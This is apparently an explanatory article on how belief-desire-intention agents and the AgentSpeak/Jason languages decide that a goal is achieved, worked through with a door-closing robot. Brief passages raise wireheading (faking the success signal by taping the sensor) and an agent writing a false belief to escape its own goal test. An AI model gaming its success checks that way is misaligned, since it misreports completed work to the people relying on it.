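# Goals judged by belief: how BDI agents and belief-space planners decide that a goal has been reached

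## Three ways to decide that a goal has been reached

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot with cameras and motors or a program that receives and sends messages over a network. An agent with a goal needs a rule for when to stop working on it. In one long tradition of agent programming, the agent stops when its stored description of the world includes what it set out to achieve. If that description is wrong, the agent may stop too early or too late.

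That tradition is called belief-desire-intention, or BDI. It builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 argument that intentions play their own part in human reasoning and can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Computer scientists adopted the three terms. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a logic for such agents and a working example, OASIS, an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport. Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, and other agents worked out the landing order. BDI is still in use. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) lists health care, drone coordination and cyber-security among the uses researchers have proposed for it. Planning programs that search over belief states, which are summaries of what the planner knows, use a closely related stopping rule.

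### What a BDI agent stores

In a BDI program, the words "belief", "desire" and "intention" name parts of the software. For Rao and Georgeff, the beliefs are the component that holds information about the environment, which the system updates after each act of sensing. This component may be a single variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. The desires hold the system's objectives, and the intentions hold its currently chosen course of action.

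"The robot believes that the door is shut" means that the statement "the door is shut" is in the robot's belief base or follows from it. The belief base is the stored set of statements that the program currently treats as true. These statements can be false, so the door itself may be open. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes an agent's beliefs as a "possibly partial, possibly inaccurate" view of its environment.

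A goal is a state of affairs the agent is working to bring about. Some authors distinguish goals from desires because an agent's desires can conflict. The difference hardly matters for a simple robot. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) treats them as the same because its robot has a fixed set of tasks and adopts every desire as a goal at once.

The program runs in a loop, which Baiardi and colleagues divide into three phases for agents in AgentSpeak, a widely used BDI language. In the sensing phase, the agent collects percepts, which are statements produced by its sensing, and messages from other agents, then updates its beliefs. In the deliberation phase, it picks one event, such as a new belief or goal, selects a plan to handle it, and decides which of its intentions to advance. In the third phase, it carries out one action from that intention, and then the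 loop starts again. A programmer has usually written the plans beforehand.

### A robot and a door

Suppose that a robot works in an office corridor and someone orders it to shut a door. The door frame has a contact sensor, a switch that the door presses when it closes, and the sensor sends its reading to the robot by radio. As long as the reading "pressed" keeps arriving, the robot's belief base contains the statement that the door is shut. When the reading changes or stops, the robot deletes the statement. The robot has one plan for the job: drive to the door, push it, back away. (The example has a precedent. The documentation of JS-son, a JavaScript library for programming agents, reworks an older example in which a porter agent locks and unlocks the door of a room on request.)

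When has the robot reached its goal? Write *s* for "the door is shut", *B* for the robot's belief base and *W* for the actual state of the world. There are three candidate tests:

- The plan has finished. The robot has driven, pushed and backed away.
- The goal formula is believed. In symbols, *B* ⊨ *s*: the statement *s* follows from what the robot has stored.
- The goal formula is true. In symbols, *W* ⊨ *s*: the door is in fact shut.

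A goal is procedural if it counts as done when the first test is met, and declarative if it counts as done only when the second is met. When nothing goes wrong, all three tests give the same result, so they are easy to confuse.

The robot can finish its plan without closing the door. If a rucked carpet stops the door a hand's breadth short of the frame, the robot still completes every step and backs away, leaving the door open. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The goal can also be reached before the robot pushes the door, for example if a draught slams it shut while the robot is still halfway down the corridor.

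If the sensor works, the same two incidents also show that finishing a plan is different from believing that the goal has been reached. After the carpet incident, the robot has finished its plan but does not believe that the door is shut. After the draught, it believes that the door is shut with two steps of the plan still to go. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this difference with a hungry cat that plans to jump from a chair to a table where there is food. In one version, a human moves the food, and the cat completes its plan and finds an empty table. In another, the cat finds food on a shelf along the way and abandons the rest of the plan.

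Their remedy is a program construct, Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), which they read as "achieve *s* using the set of plans *P*, failing if *f* becomes true". If *s* or *f* already holds, the agent does nothing. If either becomes true while a plan is running, the agent stops the plan. If the plan finishes and neither holds, the agent tries again from its current state. A door robot built this way pushes a second time after the carpet incident and turns back mid-corridor after the draught. It doesn't set off at all if it already believes the door is shut.

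When the sensor fails, the robot's belief may not match the state of the door. If the switch jams in the pressed position, or a cleaner tapes it down, the robot goes on believing that the door is shut when it is open. If the sensor's battery is flat, the robot can shut the door and never come to believe it. If the switch is jammed and a rucked carpet keeps the door from shutting, the robot can finish its plan and believe that the door is shut, so both tests it is able to run wrongly indicate success. The robot may also be unable to record any doubt. The practical system that Rao and Georgeff describe holds only simple statements about the present, without "or" or "if", so it cannot record that either the door is shut or the switch has jammed.

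Standard teaching material includes the first two tests but not the third. *Practical Reasoning Agents* (Payne, 2013), a set of lecture slides from Liverpool, builds up an agent's control loop in stages. In the fifth version, the agent executes its plan until the plan is empty, succeeded(*I*, *B*) holds, or impossible(*I*, *B*) holds, where *I* stands for the agent's intentions and *B* for its beliefs. When the plan is empty, the agent takes in a new percept and deliberates again rather than concluding that it has reached its goal. The success function takes only intentions and beliefs as inputs, so the state of the door cannot directly affect the result.

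### Four combinations of belief and fact

A robot that uses the belief test and tries again whenever its plan ends without success is always in one of four situations.

| Does the robot believe the door is shut? | Is the door shut? | Name | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Success | Drops the goal and turns to other work |
| Yes | No | False success | Drops the goal and turns to other work; the door stays open |
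| No | Yes | Unrecognised success | Keeps the goal and pushes a door that is already shut |
| No | No | Goal still to be reached | Keeps the goal and carries on with its plan |

The robot's behaviour depends only on the first column. A "no" in that column can mean either that the robot has a stored belief that the door is open or that it has no belief about the door, because the test checks only for the statement that ends the goal.

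The two errors have different consequences. After a false success, the robot stops trying to close the door. In the semantics of Winikoff and colleagues, the agent removes a goal from its goal set once the success condition holds, so if someone later frees the jammed switch, the robot correctly believes that the door is open but has no goal left that would make it act. The programmer would have to supply a separate plan that reacts to open doors. After an unrecognised success, the robot keeps working, which wastes power and may damage the door, but it remains at the door, where a new reading can still correct its belief.

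If no reading ever comes, the robot may keep pushing forever. Winikoff and colleagues state that a goal runs forever unless *s* or *f* becomes true. A sensible programmer would therefore add a failure condition, perhaps ten pushes without a result. But the failure condition is also a formula over the agent's beliefs, and here it would make the robot abandon the job as impossible even though it had finished it at the first attempt.

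### What a goal is about and what ends its pursuit

A goal's content is what the goal is about, and its stopping condition is what ends the agent's pursuit of it. The door robot's goal is about the door, but the robot stops pursuing it when it has a certain belief about the door. Some descriptions of these languages come close to saying that the goal is just to have the belief. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a search-and-rescue robot with the goal of being able to leave a disaster area, and glosses that goal as "a state of the world in which it believes it can leave". This gloss treats the goal's content and its stopping condition as the same thing.

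Rao and Georgeff similarly divide an agent's commitment into a commitment condition, which the agent is committed to maintain, and a termination condition, under which it gives the commitment up. In OASIS, the scheduling agent's intention was about aircraft and runways, and one of the things that could end it was the agent's belief that all the aircraft had landed in the planned order.

The goal "the door is shut" is about the door rather than the robot's belief about it, even though the program only ever compares that formula with its belief base. The programmer wrote plans that move doors, which would be an odd choice if the goal were to have a belief, since a piece of tape on the switch would achieve that faster. (Getting the signal of success by interfering with the signal is known as wireheading.) The distinction also explains why false success is an error. If the goal were about the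 belief, a robot with a jammed switch and an open door would have done everything asked of it. However, what the goal is about depends on the plans and the designer's purpose, and is not specified in the stopping rule. If an agent made up its own plans, only the designer's purpose would tie its goal to the door.

*Intelligent Agents* advises designers to measure an agent's performance by the states of the environment, not the states of the agent, because an agent that judged itself could score perfectly by deluding itself. This advice is compatible with a belief test because the designer measures performance, while the robot uses the test to decide when to stop. The designer can walk down the corridor and look at the door, but the robot must rely on its beliefs.

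The designer has little choice, because a program can test only what is stored in it. According to the same chapter, an agent's choice of action can depend on everything it has perceived so far, but not on anything it has not perceived. The designer could add a second sensor, have the robot drive back and photograph the door, or have it message a caretaker. These are all worth doing, but each one ends in another stored statement. Software can apply the third test directly only in simulation, where the simulator controls what the agent perceives and also holds the true state of the simulated door. Even then, the simulator compares belief with fact, while the agent's program still receives only its percepts.

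A belief test is therefore only as reliable as the connection between the agent's beliefs and the facts, which the formal work mostly assumes. Rao and Georgeff decline to call their agents' beliefs knowledge because assumptions about how accurate sensors are, or how fast conditions change, sometimes fail in practice. Winikoff and colleagues first define success in terms of states of the world, then give rules for a program that checks its beliefs. In their propositions linking the two, they assume that a condition holds in the world if and only if it follows from the beliefs.

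Dennis and colleagues state the assumption most openly. They used a model checker, a tool that works through every possible run of a program, to verify a search robot on a grid of nine squares. They showed that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will actually find the human, they had to add three premises: the human stays put, the motors always work correctly, and the sensors are always right, meaning that the robot believes it can see a human if and only if the two are in the same square.

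For the door, the matching premise is that the robot believes the door is shut if and only if it is shut. Each direction of this premise removes one row of the table. There is no false success if the door is shut whenever the robot believes it is, and no unrecognised success if the robot believes the door is shut whenever it is. A jammed switch violates the first condition and a flat battery the second, so an engineer can guarantee one without the other.

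Some beliefs don't come from sensors. In the cat program of Winikoff and colleagues, success means being where the food is, and a line of code updates the cat's belief about its position right after each jump, without checking that the cat landed. The search robot of Dennis and colleagues records that it is in the next square just before it calls the command to move there, which is why the proof needs its premise about the motors. Dennis and colleagues also compare two versions of a second robot, which lifts rubble off survivors. One version concludes that the survivor is free once it has moved some rubble, so it can be wrong even with perfect sensors. The other keeps lifting until its sensors show that the area is clear. They could not prove that this version will ever believe the survivor is free, because its sensors may never give that reading.

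## Commitment: keeping a goal until it is believed achieved

A robot is committed to freeing a survivor if it keeps lifting rubble until it believes the survivor is free, even when a plan runs out. Two logics from around 1990 define this kind of commitment and when it may end, and the designers of BDI languages took their stopping rule from them. The logics also include theorems that a committed agent will eventually succeed, but these hold only for agents whose beliefs are correct.

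### The persistent goal

The rule comes from the study of conversation. Cohen and Levesque (1985), in *Speech Acts and Rationality*, set out to explain requests in terms of what speakers and hearers believe and want. They defined a kind of commitment, the persistent goal, rather than treating intention as a basic notion. An agent with a persistent goal will not give it up until the agent thinks that the goal has come about or that it cannot achieve it. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, developed this into a full theory of intention. They offered the theory both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

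In the 1990 logic, a possible world is one complete course of events. An agent believes *p* if *p* is true in every world it considers possible, and has *p* as a goal if *p* is true in every world it has chosen to aim for. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the definition. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* when all of the following hold:

- GOAL(LATER *p*): in every world the agent aims for, *p* is false now and true at some later time.
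- BEL(¬*p*): the agent believes that *p* is false now.
- BEFORE(BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*), ¬GOAL(LATER *p*)): if the agent ever stops having the goal, then by that time it has come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. (The box means "always, from now on".)

Without the BEFORE clause, this is what Cohen and Levesque call an achievement goal, which an agent could drop at any moment. The clause makes it a commitment. Creel points out that the agent need not be aware of the clause, so it can be wrong about what it is committed to. In *C&L intention revisited*, Herzig and Longin rebuilt the theory in a simpler logic and identified conditions under which achievement goals persist.

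The definition requires more than the belief test in the door example, where a robot with no belief about the door carried on. Under the definition, a robot has a persistent goal to get the door shut only if it believes that the door is open.

The BEFORE clause specifies when the agent may drop the goal, but the rest of the logic forces the agent to drop it then. Cohen and Levesque require an agent to aim only for worlds it considers possible. Once the robot believes the door is shut, the door is shut now in every world it considers possible, and so in every world it can aim for. But LATER *p* is true only in worlds where the door is still open. A robot that wrongly believes the door is shut therefore cannot keep the goal, however committed it was.

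The two papers also differ about when an agent may drop a goal as unachievable. Under the 1985 definition, it had to believe that nothing it could do itself would make *p* true, while the 1990 definition required it to believe that *p* would never be true at all. A door robot with a burnt-out motor could therefore drop its goal under the first definition, but under the second it would have to keep the goal as long as it thought a caretaker might come and shut the door.

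### From persistence to success

Cohen and Levesque prove a theorem that they call "From persistence to eventualities". It says that *p* will eventually be true if the agent meets these conditions:

- Persistence: the agent has a persistent goal that *p*.
- Competence: at every moment, if the agent believes *p*, then *p* is true. Formally, COMPETENT(*p*) is BEL(*p*) → KNOW(*p*), where KNOW(*p*) means only that *p* is true and the agent believes it.
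- Hope: the agent does not come to believe, before it drops the goal, that *p* will never be true.

Behind these lies a general assumption of the theory, "no infinite persistence", which says that every agent drops every such goal sooner or later.

In the proof, the agent eventually drops the goal, because no goal lasts forever. The BEFORE clause requires that it first believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. The hope condition excludes the second belief, so at some moment the agent believed *p*. By competence, *p* was true at that moment.

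If the agent is not competent, the argument still shows that it will at some time believe *p*, but not that *p* will ever be true. In one counterexample, a door stays open forever. The robot believes that the door is open, commits to shutting it and never comes to believe that this is impossible. While the robot is on its way, the switch jams in the pressed position, so the robot comes to believe that the door is shut and drops the goal.

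Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent that is competent about its goal never wrongly believes that the goal has been achieved, but it may fail to recognise that it has been. A robot that believes the door is open when someone has shut it still counts as competent about "the door is shut".

Even when the agent is assumed to be competent, the theorem has an odd consequence. The computer scientist Munindar Singh, whom Creel quotes, applied it to the proposition that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. If Singh has this as a persistent goal, can always tell correctly whether Kohl is there, and never concludes that Kohl will never get there, the theorem implies that Kohl will eventually be on the summit, even though neither man has tried to get him there.

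The derivation is valid. If Kohl stays at home, and Singh keeps believing that the goal is possible and can always tell whether it has been achieved, then Singh must hold the goal forever. "No infinite persistence" rules that out, so the premises can't all be true if Kohl stays at home. An assumption about when agents drop their goals therefore guarantees something about what Kohl does. In his chapter *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, Singh calls this backwards, because a change in an agent's internal state can't force events outside it. "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence", he writes. By incompetence he means not knowing how to achieve the goal, and an agent may not know how even if it can always tell whether the goal has been achieved.

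In Singh's own theorem, an agent will bring *p* about if it has a strategy that leads to *p* and knows how to follow it. The theorem doesn't assume that agents eventually drop their goals, but its definition of "knows how" requires accurate belief. To carry out a step knowingly, the agent must know that the step's intended condition holds as soon as it does. This requirement is stricter than competence because it excludes late recognition as well as false belief. Singh adds that real know-how works only under normal conditions; for example, he knows how to drive to work, but only if his car doesn't break down on the way.

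In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) tried to repair the original theory by assuming that a committed agent which keeps its hope will at some point act on a plan, believing that what it is about to do will make *p* true. Success then follows if that belief is correct. The repair rules out success without action, but it still relies on a correct belief, now about what an action will achieve. The door robot has to be right that a push will shut the door, which depends on the carpet as well as the switch.

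### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goal. In their logic, each possible world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open. Something is inevitable if it holds on every branch and optional if it holds on at least one. The symbol ◇ means "now or at some later time".

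They define three commitment strategies, rules for how long an agent keeps an intention. In the table, *I* stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*), the intention that *p* should eventually come about on every possible branch of events, and U stands for "until".

| Strategy | Axiom | What the agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | *I* → inevitable(*I* U BEL(*p*)) | It believes *p* |
| Single-minded | *I* → inevitable(*I* U (BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*p*))) | It believes *p*, or no longer believes that *p* is possible |
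| Open-minded | *I* → inevitable(*I* U (BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇*p*))) | It believes *p*, or no longer has *p* as a goal |

All three strategies let the agent stop when it believes *p*. Any other condition for stopping also depends on the agent's own beliefs or goals, so *p* being true does not end the intention unless the agent believes *p*. The control loop in Payne's slides, which stops on succeeded(*I*, *B*) or impossible(*I*, *B*), is close to the single-minded strategy. The agent language GOAL has blind commitment built in. Programmers who use Jason, an implementation of AgentSpeak, can write the strategies as plans.

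A single-minded agent, as Rao and Georgeff define it, can give up a goal *p* slightly sooner than an agent with a persistent goal as Cohen and Levesque defined it in 1990. Cohen and Levesque's agent has to believe that *p* will never be true, whereas doubt is enough for Rao and Georgeff's, which only has to stop believing that *p* is possible.

"Until" is weak here, so an agent may also keep an intention forever. Rao and Georgeff therefore add an axiom that every intention ends at some time. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe *p*. So will a single-minded agent that keeps believing *p* is possible until it believes *p* is true, and an open-minded agent that keeps *p* as a goal until then. These results don't require the agent's beliefs to be correct or imply that *p* will ever be true.

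Rao and Georgeff add the axiom BEL(*p*) → *p*, which they call true beliefs. With it, all three kinds of agent actually achieve *p* rather than only believe they have. They concede that real agents will often find the axiom hard to satisfy, because it also covers beliefs about how their intentions will turn out. A weaker version, limited to beliefs about the present, is enough for the same conclusion.

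Rao and Georgeff object that the proofs of these theorems never use their axiom that an agent performs the actions it intends, so the results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Singh makes the same complaint about their theorem as about Cohen and Levesque's. Rao and Georgeff also object that staying hopeful, or keeping the goal, is a condition in the real world that a situated agent cannot enforce.

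To remedy this, Rao and Georgeff consider a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and preserves its beliefs while doing so. An agent preserves its beliefs if, whenever it believes something will hold after an action, it believes that it holds once it has acted. Such an agent inevitably comes to believe *p*, but Rao and Georgeff again need the axiom of true beliefs to show that it achieves *p*. They think it reasonable to expect agents to preserve their beliefs "in a world free of surprises". A program can also preserve its beliefs by never observing its environment, as the cat program of Winikoff and colleagues does.

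### Two tests at the door

Suppose first that the door is open and the switch has jammed in the pressed position. If the switch jammed before the order came, the robot already believes that the door is shut. It cannot have a persistent goal to get the door shut, because the definition requires it to believe that the door is not shut. Rao and Georgeff's axioms let it form the intention, but also let it drop the intention before it moves.

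If the switch jams while the robot is on its way, the robot already has a commitment but drops it in the corridor, because it wrongly believes it has achieved its goal. All three strategies allow it to turn back, so a blindly committed robot is fooled as easily as an open-minded one. The strategies differ only in what an agent may do when it stops believing it can achieve its goal or changes its goals, and this robot has done neither.

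Now suppose the switch works but its battery is flat, and a caretaker shuts the door while the robot is elsewhere. The robot still believes the door is open. It is competent in Cohen and Levesque's sense, and the conclusion of their theorem is true, since the door was eventually shut. But the robot keeps its goal because the success is unrecognised.

The strategies lead to different behavior here. A blindly committed robot can stop only when it believes that the door is shut, and without a reading it may never believe that. Rao and Georgeff rule out endless pushing by assumption, because their axioms require the robot's intention to end eventually and the robot to believe *p* before it does. A single-minded robot may stop believing that it can shut the door after enough failed pushes and give up, just as a failure condition would make it do. An open-minded robot can stop for the same reason,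 since Rao and Georgeff require agents to believe that their goals are achievable. It can also stop if the person who gave the order cancels it and the robot drops the goal.

With a fresh battery, the robot would stop as soon as the reading arrived. For a persistent goal, it doesn't matter who shuts the door. Cohen and Levesque define an intention more narrowly, as an agent's persistent goal to have done something itself after which *p* is true. If the caretaker shut the door, that would end the robot's goal that the door be shut, but it would not fulfill an intention to shut it.

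### Why the rule refers to belief

The main argument for a belief-based stopping rule is that a program can test only what is stored in it, so an agent can't reliably follow a rule that refers to the facts. Suppose the axiom of blind commitment had *p* in place of BEL(*p*), so that the robot had to keep its intention until the door was in fact shut. On Monday the switch works and the door is shut, but on Tuesday the switch has jammed and the door is open. If the robot receives the same readings and stores the same statements on both days, it will act the same way. Dropping the intention would then be correct on Monday but break the rule on Tuesday. The robot can be sure of never breaking the rule only if it never drops the intention, so it would have to keep trying forever, even after the door was shut.

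This argument shows that the stopping rule must depend on something inside the agent, but not that one stored statement is enough. A rule that also required the reading to last for a minute would catch some errors that the simpler rule misses. The argument also doesn't restrict how the agent forms the belief. Rao and Georgeff's theorem that a blindly committed agent will come to believe *p* also holds for a robot that believes *p* because of a piece of tape on the switch.

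The agent also cannot find out whether it is competent by consulting its own beliefs. Both logics use the same standard axioms for belief, under which every agent believes that it is competent. If the robot believes that the door is shut, it also believes the statement "if I believe that the door is shut, then it is shut", because it already believes the second half. If it doesn't believe that the door is shut, the axioms imply that it believes it has no such belief. It then takes the first half of the statement to be false, and so accepts the whole statement. The robot therefore accepts the statement whether its switch is working or jammed.

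## Achievement goals in AgentSpeak and Jason

Rao's 1996 paper *AgentSpeak(L)* turned BDI theory into a small programming language. An achievement goal in this language is a formula with an exclamation mark in front of it, so `!g` means that the agent wants to reach a state where *g* "is a true belief". The interpreter, the program that runs AgentSpeak code, treats the goal as achieved once the plan it chose for the goal has finished, without checking whether the agent believes *g*. An AgentSpeak agent checks its beliefs before it drops a goal only if its programmer wrote the check into the plans.

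### When the interpreter removes a goal

An AgentSpeak plan has the form `event : context <- body`. An event such as `+!g` (the agent has gained the goal *g*) or `+b` (it has gained the belief *b*) triggers the plan. The context is a condition that must follow from the agent's beliefs for the interpreter to use the plan. The body lists actions, further goals and changes to the belief base.

An intention is a stack of these plans. When the plan on top reaches `!g`, the interpreter raises the event `+!g`, chooses a plan for it and puts that plan on top of the stack. The plan below waits, with `!g` still at the front of its body.

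Under Rao's Definition 16, when the plan on top of the stack has nothing left in its body, the interpreter removes it, deletes `!g` from the waiting plan and carries on with the next step. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives essentially the same rule. Its only condition on *g* is that the goal in the waiting plan matches the event at the head of the finished plan, and it does not refer to the belief base.

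With a plan such as `+!shut : true <- true.`, an agent would therefore count the goal of shutting the door as achieved without moving anything. A recipe in the documentation of Jason, an AgentSpeak implementation, uses this to keep two intentions from steering the same robot at once. It gives the second intention an empty plan, `+!g.`, and so, according to a note, "considers g as achieved if some other intention is trying it".

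Descriptions of `!g` include all three tests from the door example. Rao mentions belief when he explains the symbol. Vieira and colleagues describe a state of the world in which the formula is true, and add that in practice the agent reaches it by executing a plan. Both papers give a rule that depends only on the plan.

Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge defend this arrangement in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*. They argue that the interpreter should not force a declarative reading on every goal, because programmers often want to use a plan simply as a procedure. Some goals, such as `greet_visitor`, don't describe a state. That goal is done when the greeting is over, and the agent may have no new belief afterwards.

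### Rao's waste-collecting robot

Rao's own example looks at first as if the language did check beliefs. A robot works on a road with four adjacent lanes, where it picks up waste paper and carries it to a bin while keeping out of any lane with a car in it. One plan picks up the waste, adopts the goal of being in the bin's lane and then drops the waste. Two more plans, which Rao labels P2 and P3, handle the goal of being in a lane. With more descriptive variable names than Rao's, they are:

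```
P2  +!location(robot,Target) : location(robot,Target) <- true.

P3  +!location(robot,Target) : location(robot,Here) & not (Here = Target)
                          & adjacent(Here,Next) & not location(car,Next)
      <- move(Here,Next);
         !location(robot,Target).
```

Suppose the robot has picked up waste in lane b, the bin is in lane d, and there are no cars. The robot adopts the goal `!location(robot,d)`. It believes it is in b, so P2's context fails and P3 applies. The robot moves to c and adopts the same goal again. P3 applies again, so the robot moves to d and adopts the goal a third time. If the robot now believes it is in d, P2 applies. Its body is empty, so the interpreter removes the third copy of the goal. Both copies of P3 are then finished, so the interpreter removes the second and first copies of the goal as well, and the robot drops the waste.

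Rao wrote the belief check into this particular program, in P2's context. If the robot's wheels slip on the last move and it still believes it is in c, P3 applies again and the robot tries again. If it wrongly believes it is in d, it drops the waste in the road.

Only the third copy of the goal went through the check; the other two ended because their plans had no steps left. In the semantics of Vieira and colleagues, the interpreter clears the whole stack within a single cycle, so no new percept can arrive between the end of one copy and the end of the next. If Rao had replaced P2 and P3 with a single plan, `+!location(robot,Target) : true <- drive(Target).`, the goal would end when the drive command returned, whatever the robot then believed about its lane.

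### The declarative goal pattern

In 2006 Hübner and colleagues turned this kind of check into a recipe for making a procedural goal declarative. Rather than change the language, they take a programmer's ordinary plans for *g* and rewrite them. If the plans have contexts *c1* to *cn* and bodies *p1* to *pn*, the result is:

```
+!g : g    <- true.
+!g : c1   <- p1; ?g.
...
+!g : cn   <- pn; ?g.
+g  : true <- .dropGoal(g, true).
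```

The first line is the general form of P2. If the agent already believes *g* when it adopts the goal, it does nothing and the goal ends.

The lines that follow add a test goal, `?g`, to the end of each of the programmer's plans. A test goal checks whether a formula follows from the belief base. If the door robot runs its plan and then doesn't believe that the door is shut, `?shut` fails, and so does the plan. Without the test, the plan would have ended the goal after the carpet incident.

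However, this test can succeed without the belief it checks for. According to Jason's FAQ, when `?g` finds nothing in the belief base, the interpreter raises an event `+?g` rather than failing the test at once, in case the programmer has written a plan to answer the question. Such a plan might message another agent or compute the answer from stored data. Under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, the test goal then ends when its plan finishes, as an achievement goal does. A careless plan for `+?shut` can therefore let the door robot pass its final test without ever believing that the door is shut.

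The last line of the pattern makes the agent execute `.dropGoal(g, true)` as soon as *g* enters the belief base, for whatever reason. In every intention that contains a plan for `+!g`, this command removes that plan and anything stacked on top of it, then resumes the plan below at the step after `!g`. If a draught slams the door while the door robot is still in the corridor, the robot can therefore turn round. The command `.dropGoal(g, false)` also removes the plan but makes the plan below fail, for cases where the agent has concluded that *g* is impossible.

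With this pattern alone, the agent gives up after one failed attempt. Hübner and colleagues add `-!g : true <- !g.`, which adopts the goal again after a failure, and `+!g : true <- !g.`, which does the same when no other plan is usable. With both lines, the agent is blindly committed. If the programmer also names a belief *f* that means the goal has become impossible, the line `+f : true <- .dropGoal(g, false).` makes the agent single-minded.

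The recipe is still in use. Jason's developers updated the documentation for a new website with version 3.3 in February 2024, according to the release notes (Jason, 2024). In the documentation's version for single-minded agents, each plan still ends with `?g`, so it succeeds only if the agent believes *g* afterwards. The last line is now `+g <- .succeed_goal(g).`, which uses the command's new name, and the counterpart command is `.fail_goal`. Jason's reference pages describe the two as aborting a goal "with success" and "with failure". Lecture slides from the University of Liverpool also present the pattern under the new name. Programmers can use a directive, `{ begin smc(g,f) }`, to generate the extra lines around their ordinary plans.

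The documented version also includes a plan that the 2006 pattern lacks, `+!g : .intend(g).`, which does nothing and finishes if the agent already has an intention to achieve *g*. This avoids duplicate work, but the interpreter treats a goal as achieved when its plan finishes. If the caretaker orders the robot to shut the door and report back, and the night guard then gives the same order, the guard could get a report while the robot is still on its way to the door.

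### Goals that end without the belief

Hübner and colleagues illustrate their patterns with a museum robot that keeps its battery charged, patrols at night and cleans by day. Each of these goals relates to belief in a different way.

Charging is a maintenance goal, meaning that the agent should keep *g* true. The 2006 pattern starts with *g* as an initial belief. The next line, `-g : true <- !g.`, makes the agent pursue *g* whenever it loses that belief. Hübner and colleagues remark that the agent's first look at the environment may already show the initial belief to be wrong.

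The opening assumption gives the agent a belief in *g* that it can later lose, and losing it produces the event `-g`. Jason's documentation now gives the maintenance pattern without this assumption. An agent that runs only the lines printed there and starts with no belief about *g* would never get that event, so it would never start work on *g*. The older version, which includes the assumption, fails if the assumption is false and nothing removes it.

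The patrol goal can never pass a belief test. When night falls, the robot adopts `!patrol` and follows a plan to wander. The pattern adds the test `?patrol` to the end of this plan, but no percept or plan ever puts `patrol` into the belief base, so the test always fails and the robot sets off again. Hübner and colleagues call the goal "in some sense, deliberately unachievable". The programmer named `night` as the motivation for the goal, so when the robot stops believing that it is night, it executes `.dropGoal(patrol, true)`, and the interpreter records a success even though the robot never believed `patrol`.

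The goal `clean(X,Y)` is motivated by the belief `waste(X,Y)`, so it ends successfully when the robot no longer believes there is waste at that spot. The plan is to pick up the waste, carry it to the bin and drop it there. But if the robot stops perceiving the waste as soon as it has picked it up, it loses the motivation and may abandon the plan with the waste still in its gripper. A goal that ends when a belief disappears can therefore go wrong because of a missing percept, just as the door robot's goal can because of a false one.

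### The door, cycle by cycle

In the door robot's program, an order triggers the first plan, which adopts the goal and then reports to whoever gave the order. The other lines follow the declarative goal pattern, using Jason's current name for the final command.

```
O  +order : true <- !shut; report.
A  +!shut : shut <- true.
B  +!shut : true <- go(door); push; back_away; ?shut.
C  +shut  : true <- .succeed_goal(shut).
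```

In each cycle, after updating the beliefs, Jason handles at most one event and executes one step of one intention. If the door is open and everything works, the run goes as follows, leaving out the cycles in which the robot only waits for its motors.

| Cycle | New percept | Event handled | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `order` | `+order`: plan O becomes an intention | `!shut`, which raises `+!shut` |
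| 2 | None | `+!shut`: A's context fails, so B goes on top of O | `go(door)` |
| 3 | None | None | `push` |
| 4 | `shut` | `+shut`: plan C becomes a second intention | `.succeed_goal(shut)`, which takes B off the stack |
| 5 | None | None | `report` |

In cycle 4 the interpreter has two intentions to choose from. If it advances the older one first, the robot backs away and the goal ends a cycle later. In the order shown, the plan containing `back_away` is removed before that step runs, so the robot sends its report while still leaning on the door. A careful programmer would move `back_away` into plan O, after `!shut`.

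The final test also depends on timing. If the radio takes several cycles to deliver the reading, the robot may reach `?shut` before the belief arrives. The plan then fails even though the door is shut, and without a line to retry it, the robot drops the whole intention, including the report. For plans that depend on a declarative goal, Jason's documentation suggests another construction, `.wait(shut)`, which holds the plan until the agent has the belief.

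**A faulty percept.** If the switch jams in the pressed position just after the robot has pushed against a door stuck on the carpet, cycle 4 runs exactly as before. An excerpt archived by SourceForge (2009) shows that Jason's code goes through the incoming percepts, attaches the same percept label to each and raises an event if the belief base has changed. This procedure does not distinguish correct readings from faulty ones. If the switch jams before the order comes, the goal ends sooner. The robot already believes `shut` in cycle 2, so the interpreter chooses plan A and the robot sends the report without having moved.

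**A mental note.** A programmer who distrusts the radio might have the robot record the result itself, by putting `+shut` after `push` in plan B. The cat and the search robot of the earlier examples update their positions in this way. In cycle 4 the robot then executes `+shut`, which writes the belief into the belief base and raises the event `+shut`. Jason's developers confirm in their list of questions that the one instruction has both effects. Plan C responds in cycle 5, and the robot reports in cycle 6. Without plan C the goal would still end, since `?shut` would find the note. The carpet makes no difference to any of this, because the note records only that the robot got as far as that line. (An agent that wrote such a note in order to be rid of its goal would be tampering with its own test, a possibility that needs an agent able to choose its plans for that reason.)

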